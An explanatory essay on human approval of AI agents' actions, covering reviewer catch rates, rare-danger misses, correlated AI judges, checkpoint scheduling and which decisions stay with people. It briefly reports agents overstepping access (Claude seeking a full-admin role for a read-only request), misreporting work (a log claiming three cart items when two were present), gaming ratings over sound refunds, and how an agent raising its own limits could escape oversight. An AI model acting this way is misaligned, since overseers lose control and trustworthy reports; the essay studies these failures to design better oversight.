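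Long records are harder to check than single actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that used a web browser. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it even though the cart held two.

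The researchers then designed a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In another study of 12 people, participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Similarly, the scientists in Passi and Singh's laboratory at first accepted an answer based on a single fly. Three studies of 12 people can't give a dependable error rate, but they suggest that a more readable record can increase trust without improving judgment.

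Approval prompts sometimes give people little information to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that uninformative prompts had contributed to 31. For instance, a prompt asking to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do, so reading the prompt carefully would not change how often people approve it.

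### Why people miss rare dangers

Yan's participants, who reviewed every action, blocked about 60% of those that overreached, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of far more dangerous commands. The studies differ in many ways, including that Yan's participants read plain descriptions of the actions. How often harmful actions appeared probably matters a good deal. Seven of Yan's 18 actions overreached, whereas each tester saw only one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts.

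People miss more targets when targets are rare, a problem psychologists have studied in baggage screening and radiology. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers are also susceptible to this effect.

Signal detection theory separates two possible causes. Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The criterion, $c$, measures how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. In the theory's standard form, with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution,

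$$\text{catch rate} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad \text{false-block rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Take a hypothetical reviewer whose sensitivity stays at 2 while the criterion rises:

| Criterion | Dangerous commands caught | Harmless commands refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% |

This person can recognise danger equally well in all three rows, but after a long run of harmless commands, they need far more evidence before refusing the next.

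Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how readily they reported a target) shifted strongly, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) showed no reliable change. Professionals didn't differ significantly from novices. The true shift is probably smaller than the reported average, because small studies tended to find larger effects, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. The findings also may not apply to reading shell commands, which is a different task from looking for a knife in an X-ray image.

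The testers' catch rate of 13.6% is close to the bottom row of the table, so it doesn't prove that they couldn't recognise a dangerous command. To show whether they could, Anthropic would need to report how often they refused harmless ones. But the rarity of dangerous commands probably doesn't fully explain the low rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people searching for rare targets in the laboratory can miss 40% or more. Anthropic's testers missed 86%, and many of them probably weren't looking for danger.

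The low-prevalence effect is hard to remove. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list remedies that failed, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't yet looked at. They reduced misses by scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches and telling participants after each known target whether they had found it. But this mostly helped people find targets that resembled the planted ones. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal to plant errors in agents' work may have the same limit. A clerk who practises on planted duplicate refunds may get better at spotting duplicates but no better at spotting a payment to the wrong account.

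### Whether a second AI reviewer would help

If a person adds so little, a company might add another model instead. The gain depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI models that judged the quality of other systems' work, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The standard formula for the number of independent judges that $n$ correlated ones are worth is

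$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With $n = 10$ and $\rho = 0.21$, the formula gives about 3.5 independent judges, which matches the paper's estimate. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number to five. Errors overlapped more among the most accurate models, which a careful buyer would choose, even when the models came from different companies.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found shared errors between ordinary language models and a newer kind that returns only probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a much higher correlation, 0.74 to 0.82, when it compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. That figure overstates the problem because some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same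 direction. None of these studies tested models that approve agents' actions, so the extent of shared errors in that setting is unknown.

Jing and colleagues tested pairs of permission reviewers on 1,215 requests drawn from public access-control examples. Their best model wrongly approved one forbidden request. A second reviewer caught it but refused 171 permitted requests that the first had allowed. Putting the best model behind a weak one removed 260 of the weak model's 261 wrong approvals, but the best model alone made the same single wrong approval and allowed 109 more permitted requests than the pair did. A company choosing between one good reviewer and two of mixed quality should probably use the good one.

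### A trial that could settle it

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, found no earlier research on how developers decide individual requests as they come up during development. Tests so far have compared software with people who had no stake in the outcome, or have measured people and software on different cases.

An independent trial would recruit developers who already know their agent well and have them use it on their own projects for several weeks. One group would see every approval prompt, and another would see only a few risky ones a day, to test whether people review prompts better when danger is less rare. The researchers would plant some clearly dangerous commands, modified so that approving them did no harm. They would also collect ambiguous actions that the agent proposed by itself, and run the automated reviewer on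 every case a person judged, including the harmless ones.

To decide what the user authorised in ambiguous cases, the researchers could ask the user later, away from the prompt and with the consequences explained. An independent engineer could judge the same cases to check for hindsight bias in the user's answers.

If each developer in the trial saw one planted command, about 80 people per group would usually be enough to distinguish a 60% catch rate from an 80% one. Finding enough ambiguous actions would take longer, because researchers would have to wait for them to occur.

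Anthropic could answer some of the questions sooner from data it may already hold. It could publish how often its 1,053 testers refused harmless commands and describe the 110 dangerous commands that neither the testers nor auto mode stopped.

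## When asking a person is worth the interruption

A reviewer who misses most dangerous commands can still be worth asking if the question takes little time to answer and the possible damage is large. Whether to ask depends on four quantities: the chance $p$ that the proposed action is harmful, the person's catch rate $d$, the loss $L$ if a harmful action goes ahead, and the burden $c$ of the prompt, which is mostly the person's time.

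Without a prompt, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, the person stops a share $d$ of the harmful actions, which reduces the expected loss to $p(1-d)L$ but costs $c$ every time. Asking therefore pays when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

People also refuse harmless actions. If they do so at a rate $f$, and each mistaken refusal costs $B$ in delay and rework, the condition becomes

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,B$$

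### A ten-second prompt

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and does $2,000 of damage. A developer whose time costs $60 an hour takes ten seconds to answer a prompt, so each prompt costs about $0.17. These costs and the harm rate are invented, but the catch rates in the table come from Anthropic's test, which Willison also reports: 13.6% for the paid testers overall, about 5% for testers late in a session, and 89% for auto mode.

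| Person's catch rate | Automated reviewer in front | Loss if harmful | Harm the prompt prevents, on average | Worth $0.17? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | None | $2,000 | $0.27 | Yes |
| 5% | None | $2,000 | $0.10 | No |
| 13.6% | Catches 89% | $2,000 | $0.03 | No |
| 5% | Catches 89% | $200,000 | $1.10 | Yes |

The third row assumes that people are as good at catching what the software misses as at catching anything else. Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed. At that rate, the prompt would be worth about one cent.

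In the last row, asking the developer is worth the interruption but gives little protection. It reduces the expected loss remaining after automated review from $22 to $20.90 per action. A backup that cut the damage from $200,000 to $2,000 would reduce that $22 to $0.22.

False blocks could easily change the result in the first row. If the developer refuses 2% of harmless commands and loses five minutes each time, each prompt costs an average of $0.10 more and only breaks even. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the actual effect without the testers' false-block rate.

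The cost of the interruption is also uncertain. Shukla and colleagues count an unnecessary question from Hedwig, their learning agent, as two seconds of a developer's time, or about $0.03. At that price, even the tired reviewer in the second row is worth asking. If the prompt breaks the developer's concentration and takes a full minute, asking is worthwhile only in the last row, and only barely.

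### Chow's reject rule

The idea of accepting some loss to avoid a risky automatic decision is much older than AI agents. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated reading badly printed characters as a problem of minimising expected risk. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for when a machine should reject a case, or decline to classify it, and how error and rejection rates trade off. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of the rule, in which the machine rejects a case whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting.

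*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyzes the case of two possible answers. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as a loss of 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be correct. Whether that probability is 88% or 96% makes no difference to the decision. Software that decides when to ask for approval likewise only has to determine whether an action's chance of harm is above or below a threshold. But in the first row of the table, that threshold is about one in 1,600, and telling one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 is much harder than telling 70% from 90%.

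Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to each rejection, whatever happens to the case afterwards. For approval prompts, this assumes that the person is always right. A perfect reviewer would be worth asking about any action with more than a one in 12,000 chance of harm, compared with one in 1,600 for Anthropic's testers. The less reliable the reviewer, the higher the chance of harm must be before asking is worthwhile.

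### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied similar reasoning to deciding when to ask users what they want. His test system, LookOut, read a newly opened email, estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule something, then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. Horvitz gave each option one value for when the user wanted help with scheduling and another for when they didn't. LookOut weighted these values by the estimated chance of each case and picked the option with the highest expected value.

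For example, suppose opening the calendar is worth 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not. Doing nothing is worth 0.2 if the user wanted the calendar and 1 if not, and asking is worth 0.8 either way. LookOut should then do nothing if the chance that the user wants the calendar is below 25%, ask if it is between 25% and 80%, and open the calendar if it is above 80%. If the user is so busy that a question is worth only 0.5, asking is never the best option.

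Horvitz also studied when to interrupt. He found that the time people spent on a message before turning to scheduling rose with the message's length and then levelled off, and he had LookOut delay its offers accordingly. An approval prompt can't always wait like this, because the agent may have nothing else to do. When it can, moving the prompt to a natural break makes it less disruptive without removing the check.

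Users of Horvitz's LookOut could answer its question reliably because they knew whether they wanted to see their calendar, but a developer asked to approve a setup script may not know whether it is safe. Horvitz's framework can handle this if the value it assigns to asking reflects how often people give the wrong answer.

### Prompts compete for attention

The table treats each prompt separately, but people answer many in a row, and each may leave them less attentive to the next. Let $K$ be the total expected loss behind the prompts a designer keeps, and $R$ the total behind those the designer removes. If people catch a share $d_0$ of harmful actions when they see every prompt and $d_1$ when they see only the ones kept, they prevent $d_0(K+R)$ before the cut and $d_1K$ after it. Removing prompts therefore increases the total harm caught when

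$$\frac{d_1}{d_0} > 1 + \frac{R}{K}$$

A session might have 100 prompts. Ninety are for test commands with an expected loss of $0.10 each, or $9 in all, and ten are for changes to a live system with an expected loss of $20 each, or $200 in all. If the catch rate is 5%, removing the 90 test prompts increases the harm caught as long as the rate on the remaining ten rises to at least 5.3%. If all 100 prompts carried the same risk and the designer removed half of them, the catch rate would have to double to catch as much harm.

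The condition is easy to meet when the software can identify which prompts matter little. It is harder to meet if some of the prompts the software removes concern dangerous actions.

The main evidence that attention falls fast enough to matter is that the testers' catch rate dropped from about 17% to 5% during a session. Suppose fatigue caused the whole drop and the rate fell steadily over 50 prompts, each with an expected loss of $2. The first prompt would prevent $0.34 of harm directly but reduce what the person catches on the other 49 by about $0.24, for a net value of $0.10. Since the prompt costs $0.17, it would be worthwhile on its own but not after counting its effect on later prompts.

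That calculation probably overstates the effect, because fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant was closer to a direct test and had the opposite result. People who reviewed all 18 actions blocked a slightly larger share of the overreaching ones than people who reviewed only ten, after software had removed eight harmless ones. Eighteen short descriptions may be too few to tire anyone, so removing some would not have improved attention. Removing low-value prompts therefore looks promising for long coding sessions, but nobody has yet shown that it helps people catch more harmful actions.

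Harmful prompts may also remain too rare for people to expect them, even after software reduces the total number of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the software correctly removes 900 harmless ones, the person still sees 99 harmless prompts for each harmful one.

### Checkpoints in long tasks

When an agent works through many dependent steps, a designer can choose which steps to ask a person about, as well as how often to ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked seeing the result only at the end, but one said that checking every step would be worse than doing the task themselves. When a result was wrong, participants usually read through the steps from the beginning until they found the first mistake,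 told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that minimises the expected time to finish the task correctly. If the person last confirmed step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$, the expected remaining time is

$$T(i,j) = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_m\,\bigl(D_m + C_m + R_m + V(m-1)\bigr)$$

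Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that every step since the last check is right, the product of the steps' individual reliabilities. $Q_m$ is the chance that the first mistake is at step $m$. If it is, the person spends time $D_m$ finding it and $C_m$ explaining the correction, and the agent spends $R_m$ redoing steps $m$ to $j$. $V$ is the shortest expected time for the remaining work. A program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check, to find the best next checkpoint from each step.

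Reliable steps need fewer checks. In one five-step example, the first two steps are 70% reliable and the others 85% to 90%. A person who has just confirmed step 2 should check again after step 3, but can then wait until the end.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, mostly regular users of language models, who supervised a simulated agent in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred checkpoints and seven preferred the single check. Individual checks were 38% quicker with checkpoints because people had fewer steps to consider at once.

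The saving depended on where the agent went wrong:

| Position of the mistake | Change in total time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Both runs in each comparison contained a mistake, so the 13.5% saving applies only when something goes wrong. In a run without mistakes, checkpoints only add time. At the step accuracies the researchers assumed for the simulated agents, only about a third of runs would have been free of mistakes. Users of a more reliable agent would save less. The trial also didn't compare the schedule with approval of every step, so it supports using a few well-placed checks rather than waiting until the end, but can't show how many checks are best.

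In this model, mistakes only waste time, and the person always recognises them at a checkpoint. But in five of 40 trials in the first study, the eight participants either missed an existing error or couldn't find where it began. So a checkpoint schedule that saves time may still protect poorly against harm, especially if the agent does something irreversible between checks.

Participants' preferences were also a poor guide to where checks were needed. Many considered filling a shopping cart trivial and expected few questions about it, but agents often failed at that task. A system that followed these preferences would have checked too little there.

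### Whether the person is in a position to help

The same person's catch rate can vary. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan's *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes an operator using three factors adapted from earlier work on computer security. Opportunity is whether the operator can do the task now, which may depend on whether they are on site and not busy. Willingness covers passing conditions such as stress and fatigue, and capability covers more lasting ones such as training.

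Their example is software that collects readings from equipment in renewable energy plants. When new devices overload it, it can activate another processing computer itself, which adds capacity for 80 requests a second. Or it can text an operator, who can arrange the devices better and add capacity for 150, but works more slowly and may fail. If the operator hasn't succeeded after 50 seconds, the software activates the extra computer.

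The researchers multiply willingness by capability to get the operator's chance of success. Willingness falls steadily from 1 to 0 as stress rises from 0 to 10. Capability depends on training, which is scored from 0 to 1. Above 0.8, the operator counts as fully capable. Between 0.4 and 0.8, capability equals the training score, and below 0.4 it is a third of the score. An operator with training of 0.7 and stress of 3 would succeed 49% of the time, and an operator with training of 0.3 and no stress would succeed 10% of the time.

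Cámara and colleagues then calculated how the system would score at each combination of training and stress, weighting performance at 80% and running costs at 20%. Asking the operator was better in about 45% of the combinations, but never when training was below 0.4 or stress above 8. Choosing the better option each time scored 118.17 on average, 4.8% more than always automating (112.75) and 3.1% more than always asking (114.66). The paper reports larger gains, of nearly 8%, because it compares the better option with the worse one in each case rather than with a single policy applied throughout.

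The researchers invented the stress and training curves and didn't test them on people, so these results show only what follows from their assumptions. Their operator also carries out changes, whereas a reviewer only allows or refuses them. The distinction between opportunity, willingness and capability is still useful for approvals. Opportunity affects how long an answer takes, since a refund has to wait if the shop's clerk is at lunch. Willingness and capability affect the catch rate. A clerk who can recognise 80% of false claims, but reads only half of them properly by late afternoon, catches 40%. The shop might do better to hold a $500 claim until morning than to make it the clerk's 180th case of the day.

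Later work extended this approach. *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Garlan and colleagues) argues that a system should adjust how it involves operators based on their training, attention and ability. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) considers when the system should explain itself, and *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) considers how to prepare operators for a task. If such measures work, a designer can improve the catch rate rather than treat it as fixed.

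### Where the estimates fail

The rule depends on accurate estimates, and the system under review often supplies the chance of harm. Suppose an action has a one in 100 chance of doing $2,000 of damage, but the agent puts it at one in 10,000. With a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions, asking is worth $2.72, but the software calculates $0.03 and doesn't ask. Such errors aren't random, because the mistake that makes an action harmful can also make the agent rate it as safe. For example, an agent that cancels the wrong job because the names are similar also believes that the job belongs to the user.

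Researchers on reject rules have run into a milder form of this problem. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, also warns against applying the rule to confidence scores estimated from data. Separate thresholds for refunds, deletions and messages might help an agent whose errors differ between kinds of action, but they wouldn't help much with an action that the agent has misunderstood.

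Learning from experience can make the reliability estimate worse when mistakes go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues suggest updating each step's estimated reliability as the agent succeeds or fails. Suppose the software starts as if it had seen seven successes and three failures, then records 30 successes. Its estimate rises from 70% to 92.5%. If three of those successes were actually unnoticed mistakes, the estimate should be 85%. The higher estimate leads to fewer checks, so people notice fewer mistakes and the estimate rises again.

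Even an accurate approval record may be too short to justify removing the check. The refund agent raises its limit after 100 approvals in a row. If all 100 refunds were correct, the true share of bad ones could still plausibly be as high as 3%. If a clerk's minute costs $0.50 and the clerk catches 60% of bad claims, asking about a $35 refund is worth the cost whenever more than 2.4% of claims are bad, so 100 approvals aren't enough to show that the clerk is no longer needed. For the developer's ten-second prompt, where the threshold is one in 1,600, it would take nearly 5,000 actions without a harmful one to be 95% confident that asking isn't worthwhile.

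The loss is also hard to estimate when it falls on somebody else. The developer spends the ten seconds, but a colleague may lose the files. If the developer bears only a tenth of a $2,000 loss, the prompt is worth less than $0.03 to them, so switching it off is rational. Michigan's unemployment agency had an even worse incentive because it collected money from people it wrongly accused of fraud, so some of the harm would have looked like income in its accounts. Whoever sets the threshold has to count everyone's losses, and some, such as a false accusation, have no agreed dollar value. That is one reason an institution might reserve certain decisions for people regardless of the calculation.

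Averages are also misleading when a few disasters account for most of the damage. Imagine that 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions cost $100 and one costs $1.9 million. The average is still about $2,000, as in the table. But a company that reviewed 100 past incidents would have a 90% chance of finding no disaster among them. If it found none, it would put the average loss at $100, value the prompt at about one cent, and stop asking for approval.

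In that example, a single action causes 95% of the damage, so the reviewer's catch rate on ordinary mistakes hardly matters. A single loss of $1.9 million might also put a small company out of business, which makes it worse for that company than 19,000 losses of $100. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems. This avoids relying on the agent's estimate of its own reliability, but someone still has to identify in advance which actions could be that costly.

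## Which decisions should stay with people

If an agent asks for approval only when the check is worth a person's time, no decision is permanently reserved for people, because the agent's record could improve enough that asking is no longer worthwhile. Some people think certain decisions should wait for a person however reliable the system appears. It is hard to specify those decisions without including nearly everything.

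The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has asked to approve. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, lists customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty as factors to consider in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times). Pan also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, so requiring approval for many kinds of action is expensive. Neither list mentions changes to the agent's own permissions, which are the decisions that most need to stay with people.

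### Effects nobody can undo

Irreversibility is a reason to ask for approval first, because reviewing a permanent mistake afterwards can only prevent the next one. But it is a poor test for single actions. The refund agent's emails can't be unsent, so if every irreversible action needed approval, a clerk would have to read 200 messages a day telling customers that their money is on its way.

If a shop's AI system mistakenly issues a thousand refunds of $35, each one looks reversible because the shop can try to recall it. Together they cost $35,000, and to recover the money the shop must send a thousand separate requests to customers who may have spent it. A limit on the day's total refunds will prevent this, even when each refund is too small to exceed a per-refund limit.

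Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in one of IMDA's case studies, uses this kind of limit for payroll. Before each monthly run, its human resources director authorises the agent to use certain employee records and caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The director makes one decision a month about the total instead of approving every salary.

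Whether an action can be undone often depends on how the system is designed. A mail system can hold messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a file system can keep deleted files for a month. Either would probably protect people better than a prompt they answer without reading. But some effects are permanent whatever engineers do, and others only look reversible. IMDA points out that changing a record can be hard to reverse once it creates an obligation, such as a sale. Michigan eventually returned Grant Bauserman's tax refund, but he had gone without the money in the meantime. Designers should make actions reversible where they can, and leave to people the serious ones that still can't be undone.

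### Effects on someone's rights or livelihood

A company can at least partly reverse a mistaken dismissal by rehiring the employee. The case for having a person decide is instead that the employee suffers most of the harm from a mistake and deserves an explanation from someone who considered her situation.

The point at which a decision is made isn't always obvious. X0PA, a recruitment software company, keeps people in charge of shortlisting and final selection. But if an agent ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50, the other 950 are rejected without anyone considering them, even though the recruiter picks the shortlist. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports a similar problem in practice. Many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, but evidence from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),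 the UK's data protection regulator, suggested that often no person was meaningfully involved.

People may also make worse decisions than the software. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. If the software is more accurate than the manager, giving the manager the final say could lead to more wrongful dismissals.

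This objection is much weaker if the manager can only block dismissals that the software proposes. Even a manager who reviews cases poorly then can't add to the wrongful dismissals, though they may block some justified ones. That is acceptable when a false accusation does far more harm than a missed offence. But the arrangement works only if the designers don't set the software to propose dismissals on weaker evidence because they expect the manager to catch its mistakes.

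By the same reasoning, software could grant a benefit but not refuse one. But a benefit granted by mistake can still hurt the recipient later, as happened when Michigan and Australia demanded money back from people they had paid.

### Unclear authorisation

If a user tells an agent to "clean up my branches" without saying which ones, the agent must ask that user, because another reviewer, even a senior engineer, wouldn't know which branches the user meant. Li and colleagues distinguish clarifying an intention, which supplies information, from revising a goal, which requires authority. The user can explain what "my branches" meant, but that doesn't give them authority over a colleague's work.

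The agent needn't ask about every vague request. Asked to clean up branches, it could delete the user's local copies of those whose changes are already in the main code and list the others without deleting them. If the user wanted more deleted, they could say so in one message. But the agent does need to ask when a user with two running jobs says "cancel my job", because neither reading is safer than the other.

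Agents ask some of these questions unprompted. Anthropic had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped work in a sample of 500,000 turns. Claude Code stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to clarify vague or incomplete requests (13%) and to get approval before acting (11%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

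An agent usually doesn't detect that it has misread a request, so it won't ask the user about it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) accepts that agents have more room to misread users' intentions when people oversee the agents less. In one internal incident, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The request was clear, and the automated reviewer caught the mismatch by comparing the request with the action. Software outside the agent should therefore decide when to ask the user, and could, for example, block any destructive command that affects something the user didn't name.

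### Conflicts of values

Suppose a customer asks for a refund 40 days after buying a kettle, and the shop's limit is 30. She was in hospital when it broke. Refunding her would be kind, but the shop turned away other late customers last week. More data wouldn't settle the question, because the shop hasn't decided whether kindness or consistency matters more.

Li and colleagues would leave such choices, including policy goals and curriculum design, to the people or institution in charge and use AI for analysis and advice. The manager may be no wiser about ethics than the agent, but has the authority to commit the shop and can be made to defend the choice. The manager needs to set the rule but doesn't need to decide every case under it. Once the manager decides that days in hospital don't count towards the 30, the agent can apply that rule to the next such claim.

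A workable rule would require a person's decision only when the agent would otherwise have to rank two of the organisation's aims that nobody with authority has yet ranked. Requiring a person's decision for every trade-off would leave people to decide everything, since even a $20 refund limit weighs honest customers' waiting time against losses from fraud. Agents can rank aims without anyone noticing, as Shao and colleagues' simulated agent did when it learned to put good ratings ahead of sound refunds. People with authority can also choose badly, as Michigan's officials did when they set the rules for fraud findings.

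### Situations unlike past ones

An agent's record of ten thousand correct refunds is weak evidence of how it will handle a claim that a kettle gave a child an electric shock. IMDA recommends human approval when an agent behaves atypically, such as by opening a database outside its assigned work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

The delivery route shows how hard it is to measure novelty. If a flood has closed the bridge, the long route is correct and the usual one is dangerous. In the refund case, 30 people sharing a forged receipt could each submit an ordinary-looking $35 claim. Together, the claims would be unlike anything the shop has seen, but none would trigger a check for unusual claims.

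A person may not handle an unfamiliar case any better than the agent. A dispatcher might know about the flood, but a clerk who has never dealt with an electrical injury may be no more likely than the agent to decide correctly. In that case, stopping the agent may matter more than getting a quick answer. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no approval policy covers it or when the human supervisor is unreachable.

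After people have handled enough cases of a new kind, they can write a rule for them and test whether the agent follows it. Unfamiliarity therefore justifies keeping a decision with people only for a trial period, unless there is a further reason to make this permanent, such as the risk of injury in the kettle case.

### Changes to the oversight itself

An agent that can raise its own refund limit, switch off its log or edit the list of reserved decisions can escape every other restriction. Raising the limit from $20 to $50 would pass most of the tests above, since it is easy to reverse, threatens nobody's livelihood and may be what the manager would have chosen. But it also determines which later refunds a person sees.

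A good record weakens the argument from novelty, but not this one. The agent earned its record under the old refund limit, so the record is evidence only about refunds within that limit. A person should approve any loosening of oversight, even if the change looks small.

Dayos, an automation company, follows a similar policy in another of IMDA's case studies. An agent handles its internal IT requests, but engineers handle permission modifications, security changes and production deployments, which make up about 10% of tickets. The agent resolves password resets and access requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because granting access also changes what somebody can do. An impostor who obtained a password through a reset might use it for days before the audit, and cancelling the password wouldn't undo what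 they had read.

The agent should be able to tighten oversight without waiting for approval. If it lowers its limit from $50 to $20 after several suspicious claims, waiting for the manager would only prolong the risk. But the lower limit also sends 70 more refunds a day to a clerk, who may then read each one less carefully. Someone could even trigger the change deliberately to hide a large fraudulent claim in the longer queue. The agent must therefore tell the manager when it tightens a limit.

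Requiring human approval every time an agent's permissions are expanded can backfire. Pan observes that agents act much faster than people change the policies governing them. People who tire of approving small extensions may grant far too much at once, as some OpenAI staff did when they allowed every command beginning with "python". Temporary permissions help. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs approval to edit files, and that approval expires when the session ends. But its approvals for shell commands are permanent for a project or command, so the riskier permission lasts longer.

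A system can also deliberately make an exception inconvenient. Anthropic designed auto mode's reviewer never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally, so a careless "yes" in the conversation isn't enough.

### Plans, actions and budgets

People can make the decisions reserved for them when they approve a plan or when they approve a single action. In Anthropic's data, people rejected 39% of plans and 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they engage more with plans, but it doesn't prove that reviewing plans catches more harm.

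A user may reject a plan because it is too long, uses the wrong software library or leaves out something the user forgot to mention. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. The agent can also revise a rejected plan and leave a dangerous step in. To compare reviewing plans with reviewing single requests, researchers would have to plant the same harmful steps in both, then count how many the agent would still have carried out after review.

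Plans also leave out details that matter. "Give the reporting tool read access to billing" would look fine in a plan, but the command in Anthropic's incident would have granted full control of the account. Reviewing actions one at a time can also miss problems with the overall plan. Every command used to restructure a shop's database might be routine, even if the plan is to run them at noon on the shop's busiest day.

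People should make each decision at the level where they can see the important fact. Aims, methods and timing are easiest to judge in a plan. The exact files, account or permissions appear only in the individual action, and the combined amount of a thousand small refunds appears only in a total.

On longer tasks, people tend to review plans and totals rather than each step. Anthropic estimated that 87% of its customers' tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, though it treats both figures as upper bounds. The company suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

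Software can limit an agent to the actions a user approved in a plan. Suppose the agent lists 20 branches it intends to delete and the user crosses out two. The software can then let it delete the other 18 without another prompt and block it from deleting anything else. The user makes one decision with the branch names in view. IMDA suggests letting people edit a complex plan rather than only accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, it suggests requiring a written justification before the person answers.

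### What the law requires

A law can require a company to build a system that people can oversee, or it can require a person to take part in a decision before it takes effect. A company can satisfy many oversight rules without anyone approving individual decisions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mainly governs the design of high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Li and colleagues summarise it as requiring that people be able to oversee these systems effectively during use, with measures proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, override its output and stop it. A company could meet these requirements with a human on the loop.

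Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human decisions for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

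Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

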